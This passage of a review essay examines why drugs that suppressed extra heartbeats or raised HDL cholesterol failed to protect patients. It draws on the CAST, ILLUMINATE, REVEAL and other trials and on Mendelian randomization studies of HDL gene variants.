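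The explanation is plausible but unproven. Lane and Tinker also mention that some patients may have accumulated high levels of the drugs. Slowed conduction does not obviously explain the extra deaths from shock. Flecainide is also known to weaken the heart's contraction, and that may have more to do with those deaths.

A trial of a different kind of drug shows how hard it is to predict these effects from theory. D-sotalol lengthens the recovery time, so it should make circuits harder to sustain. In the SWORD trial, which enrolled heart attack survivors with weak hearts, 5.0 per cent of patients on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1 per cent on placebo. Lengthening recovery too much can set off another dangerous rhythm, torsade de pointes, which may have caused the extra deaths, although Lane and Tinker note that the evidence that arrhythmia was the cause is thin.

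### Beta-blockers, amiodarone and defibrillators

If encainide and flecainide killed people by helping impulses circulate, a safer drug that suppresses extra beats might still be worthwhile. Other treatments that prevent deaths from arrhythmia offer some evidence on this, though none isolates the effect of suppression.

Beta-blockers reduce deaths, including sudden deaths, after a heart attack and in heart failure. But Hampton's group in Nottingham had found that they had little or no effect on arrhythmias after a heart attack. Because the group used arrhythmias as its marker, it lost interest in beta-blockers and turned to lorcainide, which probably caused deaths. The success of beta-blockers shows that a drug can prevent deaths with little effect on extra beats, but it does not show that suppressing the beats is useless.

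Amiodarone is a better test of suppression, because it controls ventricular arrhythmias and rarely provokes them. The CAST investigators left it out because doctors then considered it too toxic, according to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025). In a later European trial of heart attack survivors with weak hearts, it reduced arrhythmic deaths by 35 per cent but made no difference to deaths overall. A meta-analysis of more than 8,000 patients also found fewer sudden deaths but no significant reduction in total mortality.

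These results do not fully rule out the original hypothesis. A drug that suppresses extra ventricular beats can apparently prevent some arrhythmic deaths, but the patients it saves may soon die of heart failure, or the drug's toxicity may cancel the benefit. Amiodarone also blocks several other channels and acts partly as a beta-blocker, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction in sudden deaths came from fewer extra beats.

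An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock if a fatal rhythm begins, but it does not suppress extra beats. In SCD-HeFT, a 2005 trial in 2,521 patients with heart failure, defibrillators reduced deaths by 23 per cent compared with placebo, while amiodarone had no effect on survival. The cardiologists of the 1980s were therefore right that arrhythmias were killing people who could otherwise have lived for years. Their belief that they could prevent those arrhythmias by removing extra beats remains unsupported, because no treatment has clearly saved heart attack survivors in that way.

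### Patients whom the trial did not study

After CAST, guidelines told doctors to avoid flecainide in almost anyone with structural heart disease, which includes thickened heart walls, faulty valves and narrowed but stable coronary arteries. Two recent reviews argue that this stretches the result to kinds of patients the trial never enrolled. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, point out that about 78 per cent of the CAST patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack. Only about a fifth had an ejection fraction above 50 per cent, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen their arteries. Many probably still had ischemic muscle, where the proposed mechanism is most dangerous.

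The newer data are mixed. In one study of patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, 9.1 per cent of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3 per cent of those on other antiarrhythmic drugs. But doctors chose each patient's drug, and after CAST they would have been inclined to give flecainide to healthier patients. Another study found similar survival on flecainide in patients with and without coronary disease, but it included only people who had taken the drug for at least a year, so it missed any deaths the drug caused before then. A larger study found that patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on flecainide and related drugs than on sotalol, with a hazard ratio of 3.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.67 to 8.67).

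Karakasis and colleagues accept that the evidence is too weak to change practice, and both reviews call for new randomized trials. Their case also depends on inferring from a mechanism that flecainide is safer without ischemia, because ischemia seems to explain the deaths in CAST. Cardiologists also had a convincing mechanism in 1987. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, warn that researchers often overlook the difficulties of using mechanisms to decide which patients a trial result applies to.

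Suppressing extra beats may be the right aim in patients whose extra beats are so frequent that they weaken the heart, damage that is sometimes reversible. Tsiachris and colleagues describe a study of 20 such patients for whom an earlier procedure to destroy the source of the beats had failed. On flecainide, extra beats fell from 36 to 10 per cent of all their heartbeats, and their average ejection fraction rose from 37 to 49 per cent. None of them died suddenly. The study was tiny and had no comparison group, but its results fit the idea that suppression helps when the beats cause the illness.

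### Bad reasoning or commercial influence

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what went wrong before CAST. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, blames reasoning from incomplete mechanisms. Doctors inferred that drugs that suppressed extra beats would prevent deaths, but they had not identified everything else the drugs might do. Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms when researchers know every important link between treatment and outcome, know how each link behaves under treatment, and allow for the body's complexity. His example is radiotherapy for a large goitre that presses on the windpipe. Good evidence already showed that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier.

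*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) summarizes Bennett Holman's argument that commercial influence did more damage than bad reasoning. Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. The FDA and drug companies then held a conference to decide whether suppressing extra beats was enough to show that a drug worked. The cardiologist who led it had company funding, most speakers favoured suppression as a marker, and the FDA accepted it despite open disagreement. Companies later published the same favourable study several times and paid sympathetic experts to teach other doctors.

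Holman also thinks the mechanistic evidence was better than Howick allows. In about 80 per cent of the patients who had died while wearing heart recorders, a fast ventricular rhythm had led to fibrillation. The drugs could often block such rhythms when doctors induced them electrically.

A third interpretation is that doctors paid too little attention to mechanisms, since they had little reason to think that reducing arrhythmias would reduce deaths. Sung and Holman (2023), in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, observe that once the outcome of a case is known, each side can easily read the case as support for its own view.

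Howick better explains why the belief was wrong, since recordings of how untreated patients die cannot show what a sodium-channel blocker does to ischemic muscle. The lorcainide trial also suggests that researchers could make the mistake without a marketing campaign, because by Hampton's account his team shared the common belief that a useful drug had to suppress arrhythmias. But Holman's explanation better accounts for how many people took the drugs, including patients whom Lown would have left untreated. If doctors had been relying mainly on the theory, CAST should have made them wary of every similar drug. But in the year after its first results, sales of mexiletine, a related drug that the trial had not tested, rose by 45 per cent.

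## Trials of drugs that raised HDL cholesterol

Researchers have tested HDL cholesterol as a target more thoroughly than they have tested extra heartbeats. At least five drugs raised HDL cholesterol in large trials. Torcetrapib increased deaths, three others did not clearly change the rate of heart attacks and strokes, and anacetrapib had a small benefit that its effect on LDL cholesterol can explain. Because the drugs had different side effects and changed blood fats by different amounts, their trials together support firmer conclusions than CAST did.

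### How blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol

Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) circulates in the blood, mostly attached to HDL particles. *Pharmacological Intervention to Modulate HDL* explains that CETP moves cholesterol, in a storage form called cholesteryl ester, out of HDL into larger particles such as LDL, and moves triglyceride the other way. A drug that blocks CETP therefore raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol, both of which doctors want. Blocking CETP had also reduced artery disease in rabbits, and in an early study of healthy volunteers it raised HDL cholesterol by up to 90 per cent, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*.

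This plan has a weakness: HDL cholesterol is the amount of cholesterol held in HDL particles, while the hoped-for protection comes from moving cholesterol out of the arteries. A CETP inhibitor raises HDL cholesterol mainly by stopping cholesterol from leaving the HDL particles, so a patient's HDL cholesterol can double without any more cholesterol leaving the arteries.

### Torcetrapib and the ILLUMINATE trial

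Torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor to reach a large outcome trial. That trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. The investigators planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years, but stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days, because more patients were dying on torcetrapib.

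After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1 per cent in the torcetrapib group and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9 per cent. But 6.2 per cent of the group had a major cardiovascular event (death from coronary disease, heart attack, stroke or a hospital stay for unstable angina), compared with 5.0 per cent of patients on atorvastatin alone. The hazard ratio for these events was 1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19), with 93 deaths on torcetrapib and 59 on atorvastatin alone.

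That is roughly one extra death for every 220 people treated for 18 months, compared with one for every 21 in CAST. With about 750 patients in each group, as in CAST, we would expect around nine deaths on torcetrapib and six without it, a difference too small for anyone to have stopped the trial.

### Evidence that the harm was off-target

Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg in patients who took torcetrapib and by 0.9 mm Hg in the comparison group. Patients who took torcetrapib also had more sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone in their blood, and less potassium. Aldosterone is an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys keep sodium and excrete potassium. All these changes fit an excess of aldosterone, and we would not expect them from anything known about HDL particles.

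Experiments support the idea that these effects do not come from blocking CETP. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, according to the review *High-Density Lipoprotein*. In other animal experiments, it stopped arteries from relaxing normally, while a chemically different CETP inhibitor that raised HDL just as much did not. Two other CETP inhibitors did not raise blood pressure in early human studies, according to *Spotlight on HDL-raising therapies*, and people who inherit less active CETP do not have higher blood pressure.

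It is harder to show that these changes killed people. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* gives death rates for subgroups of patients on torcetrapib:

| Change on torcetrapib | Deaths with larger change | Deaths with smaller change |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in potassium | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Rise in bicarbonate | 1.5% | 0.9% |
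| Rise in systolic pressure | 0.9% | 1.5% |

The rows for potassium and bicarbonate suggest that aldosterone caused the deaths. The row for blood pressure shows the opposite of what we would expect if high blood pressure was killing people. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib*, a 2009 editorial in the journal *Endocrinology*, still considered aldosterone the likely cause, because too much of it may do damage even when blood pressure stays normal. But all three comparisons group patients by their response to a drug, like the comparisons of responders and non-responders in CAST, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

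The causes of death are more persuasive. Cardiovascular deaths rose from 35 to 49, and deaths from other causes rose from 20 to 40. Even if high HDL cholesterol were bad for arteries, that would not explain why deaths from other causes doubled.

Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, found the excess deaths only among patients on the lowest dose of atorvastatin, 10 mg, where the hazard ratio for death was 2.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.58 to 4.54). Higher doses may have protected patients from torcetrapib's harmful effects. But doctors had set each patient's dose by how much it took to control their LDL cholesterol, so patients on 10 mg differed from those on higher doses in other ways too. The subgroup result could also be due to chance.

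Smaller trials used scans to see whether torcetrapib slowed artery disease. In RADIANCE 1, which enrolled people with inherited high cholesterol, the drug raised HDL cholesterol by 52 per cent but did not slow the thickening of artery walls in the neck. When researchers combined this trial with its sister trial, they found the least thickening in patients whose LDL cholesterol had fallen most and the most thickening in those whose blood pressure had risen most, while the rise in HDL cholesterol made no difference. In the ILLUSTRATE trial of 910 patients, however, deposits in the coronary arteries shrank more in the quarter of patients with the largest rise in HDL, according to *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function*. But those patients may have taken their tablets most reliably, which would have lowered their LDL cholesterol too.

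The ILLUMINATE investigators concluded that torcetrapib had an off-target effect, but they could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself, perhaps because HDL particles laden with cholesterol work badly. They could not separate the two effects because every patient whose CETP was blocked had also taken torcetrapib.

### Whether toxicity could have hidden a benefit

If raising HDL cholesterol does protect the heart, torcetrapib's toxicity must have cancelled both that protection and the benefit of lower LDL cholesterol, and still left patients worse off. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that this is very unlikely. It estimates that the 72 per cent rise in HDL should have cut the risk by about 75 per cent and the fall in LDL should have cut it by another 25 per cent, so the toxicity would have had to raise it by about 125 per cent.

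The review assumes that HDL has a very large effect, but a milder assumption leads to a similar conclusion. In the pooled cohorts described earlier, the hazard ratio was 0.78 for each additional 15 mg/dL of HDL cholesterol. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 34 mg/dL more than the comparison treatment, which would imply a ratio of 0.57. The usual rule for LDL cholesterol is that a fall of 38 mg/dL reduces cardiovascular events by 22 per cent, according to Kausik Ray, who has led several trials of lipid drugs (interview in Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). Torcetrapib's 22 mg/dL reduction would then give a ratio of 0.86. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.49, so the toxicity would have had to raise the risk about 2.5-fold to produce the observed ratio of 1.25. If the extra HDL cholesterol did nothing, the toxicity would have had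 to raise the risk by only 45 per cent.

Eighteen months is probably too short for a change in either blood fat to have its full effect, so both figures are likely to be too high. But if toxicity explains the result, then the more protective we assume HDL is, the more toxic torcetrapib must have been.

### Niacin and three more CETP inhibitors

Later trials tested other drugs that raise HDL cholesterol but lack torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone. Two of the trials used niacin, a B vitamin that in high doses raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol and triglycerides. Nearly all the patients in these trials were also taking statins.

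| Drug and trial | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Ratio for main events (95% interval) | Ratio expected from the HDL rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) | 0.57 |
| Niacin, AIM-HIGH | 3,414 | +20% | −16% | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) | 0.94 |
| Niacin, HPS2-THRIVE | 25,673 | +14% | −16% | 0.96 (0.90–1.03) | 0.91 |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | little change | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) | 0.82 |
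| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) | 0.38 |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (non-HDL) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 0.49 |

The last column applies the cohort figure of 0.78 per 15 mg/dL to the difference in HDL cholesterol between each trial's two groups, ignoring LDL. It roughly shows what cardiologists would have expected if the cohort correlation had been entirely causal. "Non-HDL" cholesterol, in the last row, is the cholesterol in LDL and similar particles.

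The niacin trials are weaker evidence against a benefit from raising HDL than is often assumed. In AIM-HIGH, HDL cholesterol also rose a little on placebo, leaving a difference of only about 4 mg/dL between the groups. Any benefit from that difference would have been too small for the trial to detect. HPS2-THRIVE was much larger, but the ratio expected from the rise in HDL, 0.91, is still just inside its confidence interval. The result does cast doubt on the idea that the HDL and LDL changes both had their full expected effects, which together would have given a ratio of about 0.85. The ratio expected from the fall in LDL cholesterol alone is 0.94, close to the 0.96 observed.

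Niacin could also have done harm that hid a benefit. In HPS2-THRIVE it caused new cases of diabetes, infections and bleeding, and 6.2 per cent of patients on it died, compared with 5.7 per cent on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Patients in that trial took niacin combined with laropiprant, a drug that reduces flushing and may have contributed to the harm. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* suggests that niacin failed either because of an off-target effect or because it raised HDL cholesterol without improving what HDL particles do. The niacin trials cannot establish which explanation is correct.

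Dalcetrapib is a better test because it raised HDL cholesterol while hardly changing LDL cholesterol or blood pressure. *Structure-based mechanism and inhibition of cholesteryl ester transfer protein* reports that HDL rose by 31 to 40 per cent on dalcetrapib and by 4 to 11 per cent on placebo. If the cohort correlation had been causal, patients should have had 18 per cent fewer events, but the trial's confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 7 per cent.

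Patients gained nothing from dalcetrapib, even though it raised their average HDL cholesterol to a little under 60 mg/dL, a level at which people in cohort studies did well. Its failure is therefore not well explained by HDL rising too far (extremal Goodhart). That explanation could apply to stronger drugs such as evacetrapib, which raised average HDL cholesterol above 100 mg/dL, a level at which people in the cohorts died more often than average.

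Evacetrapib's results are also hard to reconcile with the LDL explanation. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by about 29 mg/dL compared with placebo, which by Ray's rule should have prevented about 17 per cent of events. Part of the reason it did not may be that the trial was too short. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* notes that the sponsors stopped ACCELERATE as futile after a median of 791 days, and that anacetrapib's benefit had not yet appeared by that point in REVEAL. Evacetrapib may also have lowered LDL cholesterol in a less useful way. Each LDL-type particle carries one molecule of the protein apolipoprotein B, so the amount of this protein indicates the number of particles. On evacetrapib it fell only about half as much as LDL cholesterol, which suggests that many of the particles remained but carried less cholesterol.

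### Why LDL gets the credit for anacetrapib's benefit

Anacetrapib is the only CETP inhibitor that has reduced cardiovascular events in a completed outcome trial. Over about four years, patients who took it had 9 per cent fewer major coronary events, though *Anacetrapib, a New CETP Inhibitor* reports no significant difference in deaths. Anacetrapib doubled HDL cholesterol, so the trial seems at first to support the idea that raising HDL prevents cardiovascular events.

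The size of the benefit suggests that it came from lowering LDL cholesterol. According to *Pharmacological Intervention to Modulate HDL*, the drug lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 17 mg/dL, and the REVEAL investigators argued that this was enough to explain the result. Ray's rule predicts a ratio of 0.90 for a 17 mg/dL reduction, and the trial's ratio was 0.91. If doubling HDL cholesterol had also protected people as the cohorts suggested, events should have fallen by more than half. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* also attributes the benefit to lower apolipoprotein B.

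HDL may still offer some protection. The favourable end of REVEAL's confidence interval is a 15 per cent reduction in events, and lower LDL would explain about 10 points of that. The remaining 5 points or so would come from an extra 43 mg/dL of HDL cholesterol, an increase very few patients could achieve by diet or exercise. At the unfavourable end, the extra HDL would have been slightly harmful. The estimate assumes that the LDL rule holds for this class of drug, and evacetrapib gives some reason to doubt that.

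Merck, the manufacturer, never applied for approval.

### Drugs that killed and drugs that only failed

Among the four CETP inhibitors, only torcetrapib clearly increased deaths. On evacetrapib, 3.8 per cent of patients died, compared with 4.1 per cent on placebo, and deaths on dalcetrapib and anacetrapib were about as common as on placebo. Judging by their effect on HDL cholesterol, evacetrapib and anacetrapib block CETP at least as thoroughly as torcetrapib. Blocking CETP is therefore very unlikely to have caused the extra deaths in ILLUMINATE, a possibility the investigators could not rule out in 2007.

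Averaging results across CETP inhibitors hides the differences between the drugs. The 2024 meta-analysis *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* combined nine trials and found no significant effect on procedures to reopen arteries (relative risk 0.93, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.07). The results varied far more between trials than chance would explain. The class includes a toxic drug, a drug that does not change LDL and a drug that lowers it, so there is no common effect for a meta-analysis to estimate.

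Companies with a CETP inhibitor in development in 2006 had to guess whether the problem was torcetrapib itself or CETP inhibition in general. Those that carried on were right that a drug with fewer off-target effects would be safer, but most were wrong to expect that removing the toxicity would reveal a benefit from raising HDL. Torcetrapib seems to have failed both because it was toxic and because its main effect was of little or no use, and the toxicity hid the second problem.

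### Replacing the amount of HDL cholesterol with what HDL does

Some researchers have tried to measure how well HDL removes cholesterol from cells instead of how much cholesterol it holds. The most popular measure is cholesterol efflux capacity. Laboratory staff load cells with labelled cholesterol, add HDL from a patient's blood, and measure what share of the label has left the cells after a few hours. Two people with the same HDL cholesterol can have quite different results.

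Efflux capacity initially looked like a better marker than HDL cholesterol. In the Dallas Heart Study, researchers measured it in 2,924 adults without cardiovascular disease and followed them for a median of about nine years. After adjustment, those in the highest quarter had 67 per cent fewer cardiovascular events than those in the lowest, while HDL cholesterol no longer predicted events. But another group, which studied patients referred for coronary angiography, found that those with higher efflux capacity had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

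These correlations come from untreated people, as did the evidence in favor of HDL cholesterol in the 1970s. The drug CSL112 provided a way to test the effect of raising efflux capacity. It consists of apolipoprotein A-I, the main protein of HDL, purified from donated human plasma and combined with fats. In an earlier trial, an infusion of the full dose raised efflux capacity to about two and a half times its starting value.

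In AEGIS-II, 18,219 patients who had just had a heart attack received four weekly infusions of CSL112 or placebo. Within 90 days, 4.8 per cent of the CSL112 group had another heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.2 per cent on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.05), so the trial did not show a benefit.

This result is weaker evidence against HDL function than the CETP trials were against HDL cholesterol. Four weeks of treatment is short for a disease that develops over decades, efflux capacity returns towards normal within days of an infusion, and the confidence interval allows for a reduction of almost a fifth. But the trial treated patients when researchers expected rapid removal of cholesterol to help most. Efflux capacity also measures only the first step, from cell to HDL particle, and a patient might not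 benefit unless the cholesterol then reaches the liver. If HDL cholesterol failed because it was an invalid proxy, the remedy is to measure something closer to the real process, but treatment aimed at efflux capacity has not clearly helped patients so far either.

### Obicetrapib

A fifth CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, is now in a large outcome trial, but its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma, presents it as a drug for lowering LDL cholesterol. The company's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) attributes the protection associated with low CETP activity to lower LDL cholesterol and explicitly rules out higher HDL cholesterol as the cause. The European Commission approved the drug for high cholesterol in September 2026, before any outcome trial had finished, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia;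 first approval worldwide* (2026). The approval requires the company to submit the final results of an outcome trial later.

That outcome trial, PREVAIL, has more than 9,500 patients with cardiovascular disease. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Sets PREVAIL Interim Analysis for Q4 2026* reports that the company expects to complete the trial by the end of 2027 if it is not stopped early.

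The only evidence so far on obicetrapib and cardiovascular events comes from two shorter trials with 2,884 patients, designed mainly to measure cholesterol. ConsultantLive's *Obicetrapib's Lipid-Lowering Effect Improves Cardiovascular Event Risk* reports that after a year HDL cholesterol was up 140 per cent, LDL cholesterol was down 37.8 per cent, and 123 patients had had at least one cardiovascular event. NewAmsterdam puts the reduction in major events at 23 per cent. With so few events, the 95 per cent confidence interval must run from a reduction of nearly half to an increase of about a tenth.

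The company also calculated that 84.5 per cent of this benefit came from changes in LDL cholesterol and lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle with an extra protein attached. This estimate is hard to rely on because the benefit itself may be zero. The part credited to lipoprotein(a) has looked weaker since November 2026, when Campbell reported that pelacarsen, a drug designed to lower lipoprotein(a), had not significantly reduced cardiovascular events in 8,323 patients. An earlier presentation, NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), reports that the HDL level patients reached was also associated with their risk. That association has the same weakness as the one between hematocrit and survival in kidney patients, who did worse on the higher dose.

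PREVAIL can test for a large effect of HDL but will be a poor test of a small one, because obicetrapib changes several blood fats at once. In the shorter trials the drug lowered LDL cholesterol by 30 mg/dL more than placebo did, which predicts about 18 per cent fewer events. A result close to that would leave little benefit to attribute to HDL. If events fell by half, cardiologists would have to reconsider HDL. If events did not fall at all, that would add to the doubts evacetrapib raised about lowering LDL in this way.

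### What several drugs can show that one cannot

A hidden side effect that cancelled the benefit of raising HDL cholesterol could explain one drug's failure, but this explanation becomes harder to defend with each new drug. It was easy to defend for torcetrapib, which had real side effects. If HDL cholesterol were as protective as the cohorts suggested, dalcetrapib would need a hidden harm that raised the risk by about a quarter, anacetrapib one that nearly doubled it, and evacetrapib one that raised it more than 2.5-fold. Each harm would have to be about the right size to cancel the benefit, and would also have to leave deaths unchanged.

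LDL cholesterol has passed the same kind of test. Ray counts five biological pathways through which drugs have lowered it and reduced cardiovascular events. A beneficial side effect might explain one of these successes, but is unlikely to explain all five.

The HDL drugs are less independent of one another than the LDL drugs, because four of the five raised HDL cholesterol by blocking the same protein, CETP. If blocking CETP protects arteries by raising HDL but also damages them in some other way, the harm would grow with the benefit, and the two could cancel out across these drugs without a coincidence. Niacin works differently, but it had toxic effects and raised HDL cholesterol too little to settle whether raising it protects the heart. The trials therefore give strong evidence that raising HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP does not protect the heart to any useful degree. They give weaker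 evidence about raising it by other means, since no drug has yet produced a large rise without acting on CETP.

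## Genetic evidence on whether HDL protects the heart

A large 2012 study found that people who had inherited a gene variant that raises HDL cholesterol throughout life had heart attacks about as often as everyone else. They had not taken a drug to raise their HDL, so a drug's toxicity cannot explain the result. The variant raises HDL cholesterol without acting on CETP. But genetic evidence can mislead too. It had strongly supported lowering another blood fat, lipoprotein(a), and in November 2026 researchers reported that a drug that lowered it had prevented no heart attacks or strokes.

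### How inheritance can work like a trial

A parent has two copies of nearly every gene and passes one at random to each child. If one of the copies contains a variant that raises HDL cholesterol, the child has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. Mendelian randomization uses this random inheritance as a natural experiment to test whether a marker causes an outcome. Researchers compare people who carry the variant with people who don't, much as trialists compare a drug with a placebo, except that the "treatment" starts at conception and lasts for life. Smoking, diet and heart disease cannot change which variants a person was born with.

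Researchers first measure how much higher the marker is in carriers. They then use cohort data to calculate how much lower the carriers' risk should be if the marker's correlation with the disease were entirely causal. Finally, they count how many carriers and non-carriers fell ill and compare the difference in risk with the prediction.

The method depends on three assumptions:

1. The variant changes the marker. If it has only a slight effect, it is a "weak instrument", and the comparison may be too imprecise to be useful or may give a biased answer.
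2. Carriers and non-carriers do not differ in other causes of the disease. Chance takes care of this among brothers and sisters. In a whole population, a variant may be more common in one ethnic group, which may also differ in diet or income, so researchers usually adjust for ancestry.
3. The variant affects the disease only through the marker. Many variants affect several things at once, which geneticists call pleiotropy. It is the genetic equivalent of a drug's off-target effect.

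Researchers can test the first assumption directly. The third causes the most trouble, because nobody can measure everything that a gene does.

### Variants that change several blood fats

In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) began with 25 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to LDL or HDL cholesterol. They compared up to 19,139 people who had had a heart attack with up to 50,812 who had not. For nine of the ten LDL variants, the version that raised LDL cholesterol was more common in the heart attack patients.

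The results for the 15 HDL variants were much less consistent. The version that raised HDL cholesterol was associated with fewer heart attacks for six variants, more for two and no clear difference for seven. All six apparently protective versions also lowered LDL cholesterol, triglycerides or both. The table lists six of the 15 variants, with changes in mg/dL and a dash where the researchers found no clear change.

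| Gene | HDL cholesterol | Triglycerides | LDL cholesterol | Heart attack risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIPG | +5.4 | – | – | −6% (−18 to +9) |
| CETP | +3.9 | – | −1.2 | −4% (−7 to 0) |
| LPL | +3.1 | −21 | – | −12% (−16 to −7) |
| LIPC | +1.9 | +6 | – | +4% (0 to +7) |
| TRIB1 | +0.8 | −10 | −1.9 | −7% (−9 to −4) |
| HNF4A | +0.4 | – | – | +31% (+12 to +54) |

If HDL cholesterol protected the heart, the variants that raised it most should prevent the most heart attacks. The TRIB1 variant hardly changed HDL cholesterol but was clearly associated with lower risk, probably because of its effects on the other fats. The HNF4A variant raised HDL cholesterol by only 0.4 mg/dL, far too little to explain the 31 per cent increase in risk associated with it. HNF4A controls many other genes in the liver and pancreas, so the variant may well affect risk in some other way.

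### Expected and observed heart attacks

The LIPG variant was the most useful because it seemed to change HDL cholesterol alone. LIPG encodes endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down fats in HDL particles, and the variant weakens this enzyme. About 2.6 per cent of people carry it. Voight and colleagues found no significant difference between carriers and non-carriers in LDL cholesterol, triglycerides, blood pressure, weight, blood sugar or signs of inflammation. They could not rule out a difference in traits they had not measured.

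Carriers had HDL cholesterol 0.29 standard deviations higher than non-carriers. In cohort studies, people with HDL cholesterol one standard deviation higher had 0.62 times the odds of a heart attack. The carriers' expected odds ratio is therefore 0.62 to the power of 0.29, or 0.87, a 13 per cent reduction in the odds. The researchers tested this prediction by combining 20 studies with 20,913 heart attack patients and 95,407 other people. The observed odds ratio was 0.99. They had calculated that a study of this size had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the expected reduction.

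They then repeated the test with a genetic score, which adds up the effects of 14 common variants associated with HDL cholesterol but not with LDL cholesterol or triglycerides. To check the method, they made a similar score from 13 LDL variants. Drug trials had already shown that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks, so if the method missed that effect, its HDL result could not be trusted.

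| Inherited difference | Odds ratio expected from cohorts | Odds ratio observed |
|---|---|---|
| LIPG variant | 0.87 (0.84–0.91) | 0.99 (0.88–1.11) |
| HDL score, per standard deviation | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| LDL score, per standard deviation | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

In the check, the LDL score showed the expected effect, which was even larger than in the cohort studies. The effect was probably larger because people live with an inherited difference for decades, while a cohort study usually relies on cholesterol measured in middle age. Neither HDL test showed the expected protection.

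### How much protection the study could have missed

Critics of Mendelian randomization often worry about weak instruments. The LIPG variant is clearly linked to HDL cholesterol, with odds of less than one in a trillion of seeing such a difference by luck alone. But the variant is rare and its effect is modest, so it explains only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in HDL cholesterol between people, which makes the estimate imprecise even with 116,320 participants. In the six cohort studies alone, the genetic estimate for an extra 15 mg/dL of HDL cholesterol was an odds ratio of 1.28, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 3.61, a range that includes both a halving and a tripling of the risk.

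The full data are more informative, but they barely exclude the expected result for LIPG, and that expected result depends on the cohorts used. The adjusted figure from the 68 pooled studies described earlier, 0.78 per 15 mg/dL, predicts a ratio of about 0.91 for LIPG carriers and about 0.73 per standard deviation for the HDL score. Both predictions are within the observed confidence intervals, so the study is strong evidence against the large effect that Voight and colleagues tested, but weaker evidence against a moderate one.

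The LDL result makes a moderate effect of HDL cholesterol less likely. On a logarithmic scale, the genetic effect of LDL cholesterol was about 1.75 times the cohort effect. If lifelong exposure magnified the effect of HDL cholesterol in the same way, even the weaker cohort figure would imply an odds ratio of about 0.58 for the genetic score, well outside its confidence interval. This comparison assumes that HDL and LDL cholesterol act over similar periods, and nobody knows whether they do.

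### High HDL cholesterol when removal is blocked

Another objection is that these tests concern the amount of HDL cholesterol, not how well HDL works. A weak endothelial lipase, like a CETP inhibitor, may raise HDL cholesterol in the blood without removing any more cholesterol from the arteries. Voight and colleagues accepted this limit. They concluded only that some genetic ways of raising HDL cholesterol do not prevent heart attacks, and they suggested looking for inherited differences in HDL function. They also warned that a measure of function, such as efflux capacity, might correlate with heart disease without affecting it, as HDL cholesterol seems to.

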